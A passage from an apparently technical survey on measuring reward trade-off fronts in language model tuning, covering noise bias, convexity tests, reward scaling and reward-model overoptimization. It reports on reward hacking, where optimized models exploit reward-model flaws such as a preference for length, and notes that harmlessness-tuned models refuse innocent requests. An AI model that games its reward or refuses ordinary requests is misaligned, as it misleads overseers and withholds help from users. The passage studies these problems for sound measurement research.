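Choosing the best checkpoint from a training run has a similar effect. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each has an independent standard error of 0.07, the best-looking one will on average appear about 0.11 better than it is. Choosing the best checkpoint at every weight pushes the whole front outward and leaves its height above the chord roughly unchanged. But a researcher who keeps the best of ten versions of the middle model and tries only one version of each end model will, on average, see a bulge of about 0.11 on a straight front. The same can happen when researchers compare many blends with a few specialized models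 and plot only the best blends.

Noise biases the outer boundary of a set of measured points outward. For any weights, the model with the highest measured weighted sum sets the boundary, and the expected maximum of several noisy scores is at least as high as the maximum of their true values. Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, illustrates this with a measure that averages the best weighted sum over many weights. In his example, lower scores are better. As he increased the noise, the measured score improved from 12.7 to 7.1, but the true score of the solutions a user would pick from the noisy results worsened from 13.0 to 13.4.

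Hypervolume has the same bias. If two models both truly score (0.5, 0.5), their hypervolume measured from (0, 0) is 0.25. If each measured reward is independently 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability, the expected hypervolume rises to about 0.30. Pooling the prompts before computing the hypervolume reduces this bias, but averaging the hypervolumes of many small batches doesn't correct it.

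More searching can make the problem worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tuned a random forest classifier for precision and recall, selecting settings on one part of the data and testing them on another. Trying 500 settings instead of 200 raised the hypervolume on the selection data from 0.643 to 0.656, but some of the selected models were dominated on the test data. Ignoring those models gave a test hypervolume of 0.638. However, a user choosing from the original front could have picked any of them, and a pessimistic version of the hypervolume that used them was 0.572, down from 0.606 with 200 settings.

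### Ways to test for a real dent

The simplest remedy is to split the prompts in half. A researcher can use one half to find the model with the largest hull gap, the mixture that beats it and the weights for comparing them. The other half then gives an unbiased estimate of the gap under those weights, with an ordinary standard error calculated from the per-prompt differences. Swapping the halves and repeating the calculation uses all the data. If the researcher tests 20 points instead of one, the threshold should rise from about two standard errors to about three, because otherwise at least one false dent would be fairly likely.

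The measurement prompts should also be new to the models. Jiang and colleagues evaluated their models on prompts from the training split, so their results may not show how the front would look on other posts. However, new prompts correct only for chance error in the scores. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that if the model that scores the options is wrong, the estimate for the best-looking option can be badly inflated even after sample splitting.

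A bootstrap shows how uncertain the whole front is. The researcher draws a new set of prompts of the same size, at random with replacement, and recomputes every model's averages and the hull gap. After about a thousand repetitions, the variation in the gap shows how much it depends on the choice of prompts. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for plain averages but useful for complicated estimates, and the hull gap is one of these.

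Each bootstrap draw must use the same prompts for all the models and keep all the responses to a prompt together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* keeps paraphrases of a question together in this way, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides paired and clustered comparisons. The bootstrap doesn't remove the upward bias of the hull gap, because every resampled front is noisy too. It therefore works best with separate prompts for selection.

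*A Calibrated Instrument* also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. The equivalent check for a front uses a middle point known to lie on the chord. To build it, the researcher tosses a coin for each prompt to choose one of the two end models, then takes a fresh response from that model. If the test finds a dent in this mixture more often than its error rate allows, the test is faulty.

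Failing to find a dent doesn't show that the front is convex. With 2,000 separate prompts and σ = 1, a measured height of exactly zero is compatible with a dent about 0.05 deep. A researcher who wants to show that linear weights are good enough should choose the largest acceptable gap in advance, then check that the whole confidence interval falls below it.

The only direct way to deal with training noise is to train each model several times. Averaging the scores of neighboring checkpoints is a partial substitute that takes less compute. In Wang's example of two training runs on a coding benchmark, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Averaging also avoids the bias of picking the best checkpoint, but it can't show how much a new seed would change the result.

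### Convexity tests from production economics

Economists have formal tests for a closely related question. They use observed firms to estimate the edge of the set of feasible input and output combinations. One common method, data envelopment analysis (DEA), assumes the set is convex and draws the tightest convex boundary around the observations. Another, the free disposal hull (FDH), assumes only that a firm could always do worse, so its boundary is shaped like a staircase. On a chart of rewards, the FDH boundary encloses the same region as hypervolume, and the DEA boundary also encloses the dents that mixing models would fill in.

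If the feasible set is convex, both estimates approach the true boundary as the number of firms grows. If it isn't, only the FDH estimate does. *Testing Hypotheses in Nonparametric Models of Production* (Kneip, Simar and Wilson, 2013) uses this difference to test for convexity. The test splits the firms at random into two groups, so the result can depend on the split. *Hypothesis Testing in Nonparametric Models of Production using Multiple Sample Splits* (Simar and Wilson, 2020) repeats the split many times and combines the results with a bootstrap, which made the test more reliable in many of the simulations. Simar and Wilson published a faster method in 2026.

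*Extending the Measurement of Composite Indicators Towards a Non-convex Approach* (2023) applied the 2020 test to the social responsibility scores of food and beverage manufacturers, with 10 splits and 1,000 bootstrap repetitions. The test rejected convexity in six of the ten years from 2009 to 2018, so a single year's result would have been a poor guide to the others.

These tests are hard to apply to language models. They need many randomly sampled observations, whereas most language model fronts have five to 20 points at weights the researcher chose. They also treat every observation as attainable, but a noisy average can lie outside the attainable set, and one model that scored high by chance would push both boundaries outward.

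*Estimating the Probability that a Function Observed with Noise is Convex* (2017) addresses a problem closer to this one. For a front, a researcher could estimate the errors in all the models' averages, simulate many sets of true averages consistent with the measurements, and count how many sets form a front with no dent. On a nearly straight front, this count would be low even if the true front were convex, because tiny errors create tiny dents. Counting the simulations with a hull gap above a chosen size, such as 0.05, would be more useful.

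None of the language model papers discussed so far reports a formal convexity test or a confidence interval for a hull gap, and there seems to be no published example of either for language model rewards. Most could have reported the interval without training another model, because every response already had a score.

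## How reward-model error changes the apparent shape

Scoring more prompts reduces sampling error, but it can't correct a reward model that measures the wrong thing or one that measures the right thing on an unsuitable scale. Either problem can change the shape of a front, and an unsuitable scale can do so even when the reward model ranks every response correctly.

### Stretching and bending the scale

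Adding a constant to a reward shifts the whole chart, and multiplying the reward by a positive number stretches it. Both changes keep straight lines straight, so a point above a chord stays above it. Adding a different constant for each prompt also just shifts the chart, because it changes every model's average by the same amount.

A nonlinear rescaling of the rewards can change the shape of a front even if it preserves the order of the scores. Suppose three models lie on a quarter circle, at (1, 0), (0.707, 0.707) and (0, 1). On each reward, the middle model scores 0.207 higher than the midpoint of the line between the other two. Squaring both rewards keeps the models' ranking on each reward but puts all three models on a straight line. Raising both to the fourth power also keeps the rankings, but it moves the middle model to (0.25, 0.25), below the midpoint at (0.5, 0.5).

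This is compatible with the proof that the front of all policies is convex, because the proof holds for any fixed set of scores. Suppose the three points are the scores of single responses. On the original scale, the balanced response is the best choice for equal weights. Taking the fourth power makes it unsupported, like the (0.4, 0.4) response in the earlier example. The front of all policies is convex on both scales, but it changes from a bulge to a straight line that no longer includes the balanced response.

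### Why comparisons leave the scale open

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses in which an annotator preferred one. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would do. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best response on one quality, but a trade-off front depends on averaging scores over many responses and adding two rewards together, which both require more than the right order.

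Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which fixes the scale by assuming that annotators prefer one response to another with probability σ(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>), where σ is the logistic function. A response that wins 90% of the time is then 2.2 points ahead, one that wins 99% is 4.6 points ahead, and one that wins 99.9% is 6.9 points ahead. Sun and colleagues show that this formula follows if differences between annotators' errors have a logistic distribution. If the differences are Gaussian instead, the lead at 99.9% is 2.4 times the lead at 90%, not 3.1 times. Annotators typically compare each response only once, so the data contain little direct evidence about which curve is right.

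An example from *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the scale can matter. One response beats a reference response 90% of the time on each of two qualities. Another wins 45% of the time on the first quality and 99% on the second. If we add a third response with those two win rates swapped, we can test whether the first response lies above the chord joining the other two. The table gives the result on four scales, which all rank the responses in the same order on each quality.

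| Scale | Lopsided responses | Balanced response | Height above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of beating the reference | 0.82 and 99 | 9 | −40.9 |
| Logarithm of the odds (the Bradley–Terry reward) | −0.20 and 4.60 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Probability of beating the reference | 0.45 and 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −0.80 and −0.01 | −0.11 | 0.30 |

The same preferences give a front with a deep dent, a straight line or a bulge, depending on the reward scale. Each of these scales is a reasonable choice. Odds correspond to the strengths in the original Bradley–Terry formula, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) trains models on the probability of beating a reference.

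Wang and colleagues recommend using the logarithm of the probability that a response beats a good reference. They argue that Bradley–Terry rewards exaggerate small improvements to responses that are already good. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, tuning on the raw reward with a β of 1 raises the probability of the second relative to the first by a factor of about ten. With the recommended scale, the factor is 1.01. The sum of the rescaled rewards is the log-probability that a response is good on every quality, if the judgments of the different qualities are independent.

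In one experiment, a small PaLM 2 model was tuned for helpfulness and harmlessness and judged by a separate evaluator. Summing rescaled rewards worked better than summing raw rewards at every KL distance tested. With the raw sum, the model usually lost on one of the two qualities. A developer who wants both qualities in each response may therefore be able to keep linear weights and change the scale of the rewards. Each response's scores have to be rescaled before they are averaged across responses, because a model's average score doesn't show how many responses were good on both qualities.

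### Classifier scores

The probability of humor that a classifier assigns to a text can't rise much once it is near 1. *Which Preferences to Train On?* avoids this ceiling by using the logit, the logarithm of the odds. A rise from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds less than 0.01 to the probability but 4.6 to the logit.

Switching from logits to probabilities can create both a bulge and a dent on the same front. Suppose that across five models, helpfulness falls from 1 to 0 and the humor logit rises from −4 to 4, both in equal steps, so the models lie on a straight line. Their humor probabilities are 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. Measured along the humor axis, the second model is then 0.14 below the line between the ends, which makes a dent, and the fourth is 0.14 above it, which makes a bulge.

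Readers can't convert a published average logit into an average probability, or the reverse. If half of a model's responses have a humor logit of 8 and the other half have −4, the average logit is 2 and the average probability is 0.51. A second model whose responses all have a logit of 1 has a lower average logit but a higher average probability, 0.73. Researchers who have kept the score of each response can recompute the front on both scales without further training or sampling. A dent that appears on only one scale is a weak reason to abandon linear weights.

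### Errors that average out and errors that optimization exploits

A judge whose scores for the same response vary slightly adds random error, which averages out over many prompts like the sampling error discussed earlier. A trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors don't change, and tuning favors the responses it overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that this happens even if the mistakes are unrelated to quality. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both Gaussian. Among responses selected for high scores, the expected gain in true quality is the gain in score multiplied by

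$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is an illusion.

Errors of this kind make a front look farther out than it is, but they don't bend it. In the earlier Gaussian example, let Σ be the covariance of the true rewards and Σ<sub>e</sub> the covariance of independent errors. Tuning with weights **w** raises the average measured rewards by (Σ + Σ<sub>e</sub>)**w**/β and the average true rewards by Σ**w**/β. Both increases are linear in the weights, so the measured and true fronts are both straight at a fixed β. Errors can bend the measured front only if the illusory share of the gain changes along it.

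That share does change when tuning pushes a model toward responses unlike those the reward model learned from. Gao and colleagues measured the effect by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment. They called its scores the gold reward, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxy reward models on them. As they optimized a language model against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL distance, the gold reward followed

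$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b\log d)$$

The first formula is for picking the best of *n* responses, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The values of *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and the method. In the first formula, the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large.

Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed the decline. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given KL distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further in KL distance than best-of-*n* selection does for the same amount of optimization. Scores of models made by different methods may therefore be inflated by different amounts even when their KL distances match.

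*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges the responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how strong optimization can lead models to systematically exploit small flaws in a reward model.

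Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL distance. The experiments fit the predicted dependence on *M* closely, including when noise changed a third of the labels. More data therefore helps slowly. If every response in the data is relevant to every prompt, the theory's upper limit rises by only about 24% when *M* increases from 3,000 to 300,000.

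The two reward models may stop being reliable at different KL distances. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL distance *K* grow in line with log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. If the humor reward model learned from a tenth as many comparisons as the helpfulness one, its safe KL distance would be about 2.3 lower. Tuning both specialized models to the same distance could then make the measured rewards accurate at one end of the front and inflated at the other.

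### Overoptimizing two rewards at once

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this problem with combined rewards in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using one reward for similarity to a reference reply and another for matching its intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged other automatic measures of wording and diversity, so no people judged the replies.

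When either reward was optimized alone, quality rose and then fell. A surface fitted to quality as a function of both rewards peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate peaks, which the paper attributes to correlation between the rewards. Training a model to reach the joint peak and stay there worked better than using the separate peaks as targets. Moving the targets up or down by 10% made the results worse.

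If the true qualities behave like this, the ends of a measured front may not belong on the true front. Tuning a model for helpfulness beyond the peak raises its helpfulness score and so extends the measured front, but an earlier checkpoint may be better on both true qualities. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the best fixed weights also depend on how long training lasts. Their method instead adjusts the weights during training to hold each reward at its target, which can help even if the front has no dent.

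*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted this method to a single learned reward model. It located the peak by comparing the model's scores with those of a gold model over several runs and kept the most conservative estimate. Both versions need some access to a more accurate evaluator, which most experiments on trade-off fronts lack.

### Does the true front bulge more than the measured one?

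At a fixed β, models specialized in conflicting rewards usually end up further from the reference model than the models between them. If reward scores become more inflated with distance, the two ends of the front are inflated most, and the straight line between them is too high. The true front would then bulge more than the measured one. This inference comes from single-reward experiments and depends on assumptions that can easily fail.

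The earlier Gaussian example, with a correlation of −0.5, shows how reward-model error could make a curved front look straight. The specialized models score (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) at a KL distance of 0.5. The equal-weight model scores (0.25, 0.25), exactly the midpoint of those scores, at a KL distance of 0.125. Suppose that every reward a model was tuned on is too high by 0.4 times the model's KL distance, while other rewards are accurate. The true scores of the specialized models are then (0.8, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.8), with a midpoint of (0.15, 0.15). The equal-weight model's true score is (0.2, 0.2), so the true front bulges outward by 0.05 in each reward.

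Changing the correlation between the rewards can reverse the result. At 0.8, the equal-weight model's KL distance is 0.45, almost as large as that of the specialized models, and both of its rewards are inflated. The true front then sags by 0.08. In this calculation, the two effects cancel when the rewards are uncorrelated, so the true front bulges more than the measured one only if the rewards conflict.

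Matching the KL distances also reverses the effect. If β is lower for the equal-weight model, so that all three models are at a distance of 0.5, the measured front bulges by 0.25. The true bulge is 0.15, because the equal-weight model loses 0.2 on both rewards while each specialized model loses 0.2 on only one. The fairest comparison for testing linear weights can therefore overstate the bulge.

The models in the middle may also be the ones that stray furthest, as Liu's extrapolated models probably did. On Llama 1, those models scored between 12.8 and 15.4 for helpfulness on the five test sets, compared with 3.9 to 6.3 for the helpfulness-specialized model. If so, the middle models' scores may be the least trustworthy on the chart, and inflated scores could account for part of their lead.

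Some rewards can't be inflated in this way. Counting tokens measures brevity exactly, so on a chart of helpfulness against brevity, only the helpfulness scores can be too high.

### When reward models share a preference for length

Many reward models overrate long answers. Gao and colleagues mention that their optimized models sometimes wrote very long answers when a short one would have been better. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* cites evidence that length can explain much of the apparent improvement from tuning against a reward model. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) tries to imitate a gold reward model with a few simple features, including length, repetition and relevance to the question.

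Such a bias can make helpfulness and brevity appear to conflict when they don't. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens and one of 300 tokens are equally helpful, but the reward model adds 0.5 for every 100 tokens. The long answer scores 1 point higher on helpfulness and lower on brevity, so both appear on the front. Without the bias, only the short answer would be on the front. The bias alone determines the shape of this false front. If brevity is scored as minus the length, the front is straight when the bonus grows at a constant rate and bulges outward when the bonus levels off for long answers.

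Correcting too strongly for length has the opposite effect. If every extra 100 tokens really adds 0.5 to helpfulness and the correction subtracts 0.5, answers of all lengths get the same helpfulness score. The shortest answer then dominates the others, so the chart no longer shows a real conflict.

A bias shared by two reward models can also hide a conflict between the qualities they are supposed to measure. Suppose two answers of 200 tokens have true scores of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a padded answer of 600 tokens has (0.3, 0.3). If both reward models add 0.2 per 100 tokens, the measured scores are (1.4, 0.4), (0.4, 1.4) and (1.5, 1.5). The padded answer looks best on both qualities and the measured front shrinks to a single point, although tossing a coin between the two short answers would give higher expected true scores of (0.5, 0.5).

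Averaging several reward models doesn't reliably remove such errors, because the models can share them. Length bias has no simple fix either. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that treating length as the only source of bias fails to prevent reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a length correction to training didn't stop overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length in the same experiments, which is a concern because most research on fronts uses fairly small models.

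The conflict between helpfulness and humor may come partly from response length. *Which Preferences to Train On?* uses a prompt that describes helpfulness as thorough and detailed, and calls for brief, casual responses when humor has a high weight. On BeaverTails, the helpfulness and humor reward models rank a pair of responses the same way only 36% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated rewards. Comparing only responses of similar length would show how much of this disagreement remains.

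### What happens when a different judge scores the front

The most direct check is to rescore a front's responses with reward models not used in training. *Which Preferences to Train On?* did this for helpfulness and harmlessness on two datasets. The outermost front stayed outermost, but the front from Rewards-in-Context, which learns from the reward models' numerical scores, fell far inside the others.

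On Anthropic's prompts, the fronts also changed shape. When harmlessness had a high weight, the models refused innocent requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores, but the new one gave them low scores. As a result, the harmless half of every front got worse on both rewards. A developer who trusted the original chart would see a trade-off in a region where the models are only worse by the new reward model's scores. This problem didn't arise on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is usually right.

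The three-reward scores analyzed earlier could have the same problem, because Shi and colleagues also tuned their assistant models on Anthropic's data. If their harmlessness model refuses too often, one corner of the plane used in the chord test is too high. They acknowledge that higher rewards alone are "not a complete argument" for a new method and print sample responses as a further check.

Changing the reward model before training can remove a front altogether. For summaries, *Which Preferences to Train On?* replaced the quality reward model with another and kept the one for faithfulness. The new method's models then all fell on a single point, and even separate models trained for each set of weights were only slightly spread out. This change would have been hard to predict from how often the rewards agreed on the original model's responses, since the original pair agreed on 43.6% of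 comparisons and the new pair on 43.8%.

Other studies use a second judge but don't redraw the front from its judgments. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) draws its fronts from reward-model scores and separately reports how often GPT-4 prefers each method's responses to the base model's. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a second evaluation clearly favored one version of the method over another, although the reward-model scores had not. None of these comparisons tests whether a front stayed convex.

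Win rates can also change the front's apparent shape, because they are probabilities and saturate near 100%. As the table of four scales showed, three responses can lie on a straight line when plotted in Bradley–Terry rewards but on a bulging curve in win rates, even if both judges agree about every response. Researchers should therefore put both judges' scores on the same scale before comparing shapes. The second judge should also be trained on different data. One of Wang and colleagues' evaluators was a larger reward model, but they trained it on the same preference dataset as the small ones, so it could have learned the same errors.

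All these checks rely on automatic judges. Human ratings of a whole front would be better evidence, although people make systematic errors too. Gao and colleagues note that annotators may choose answers that only appear to be what they wanted, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* cites a finding that tuning can make incorrect answers more convincing.
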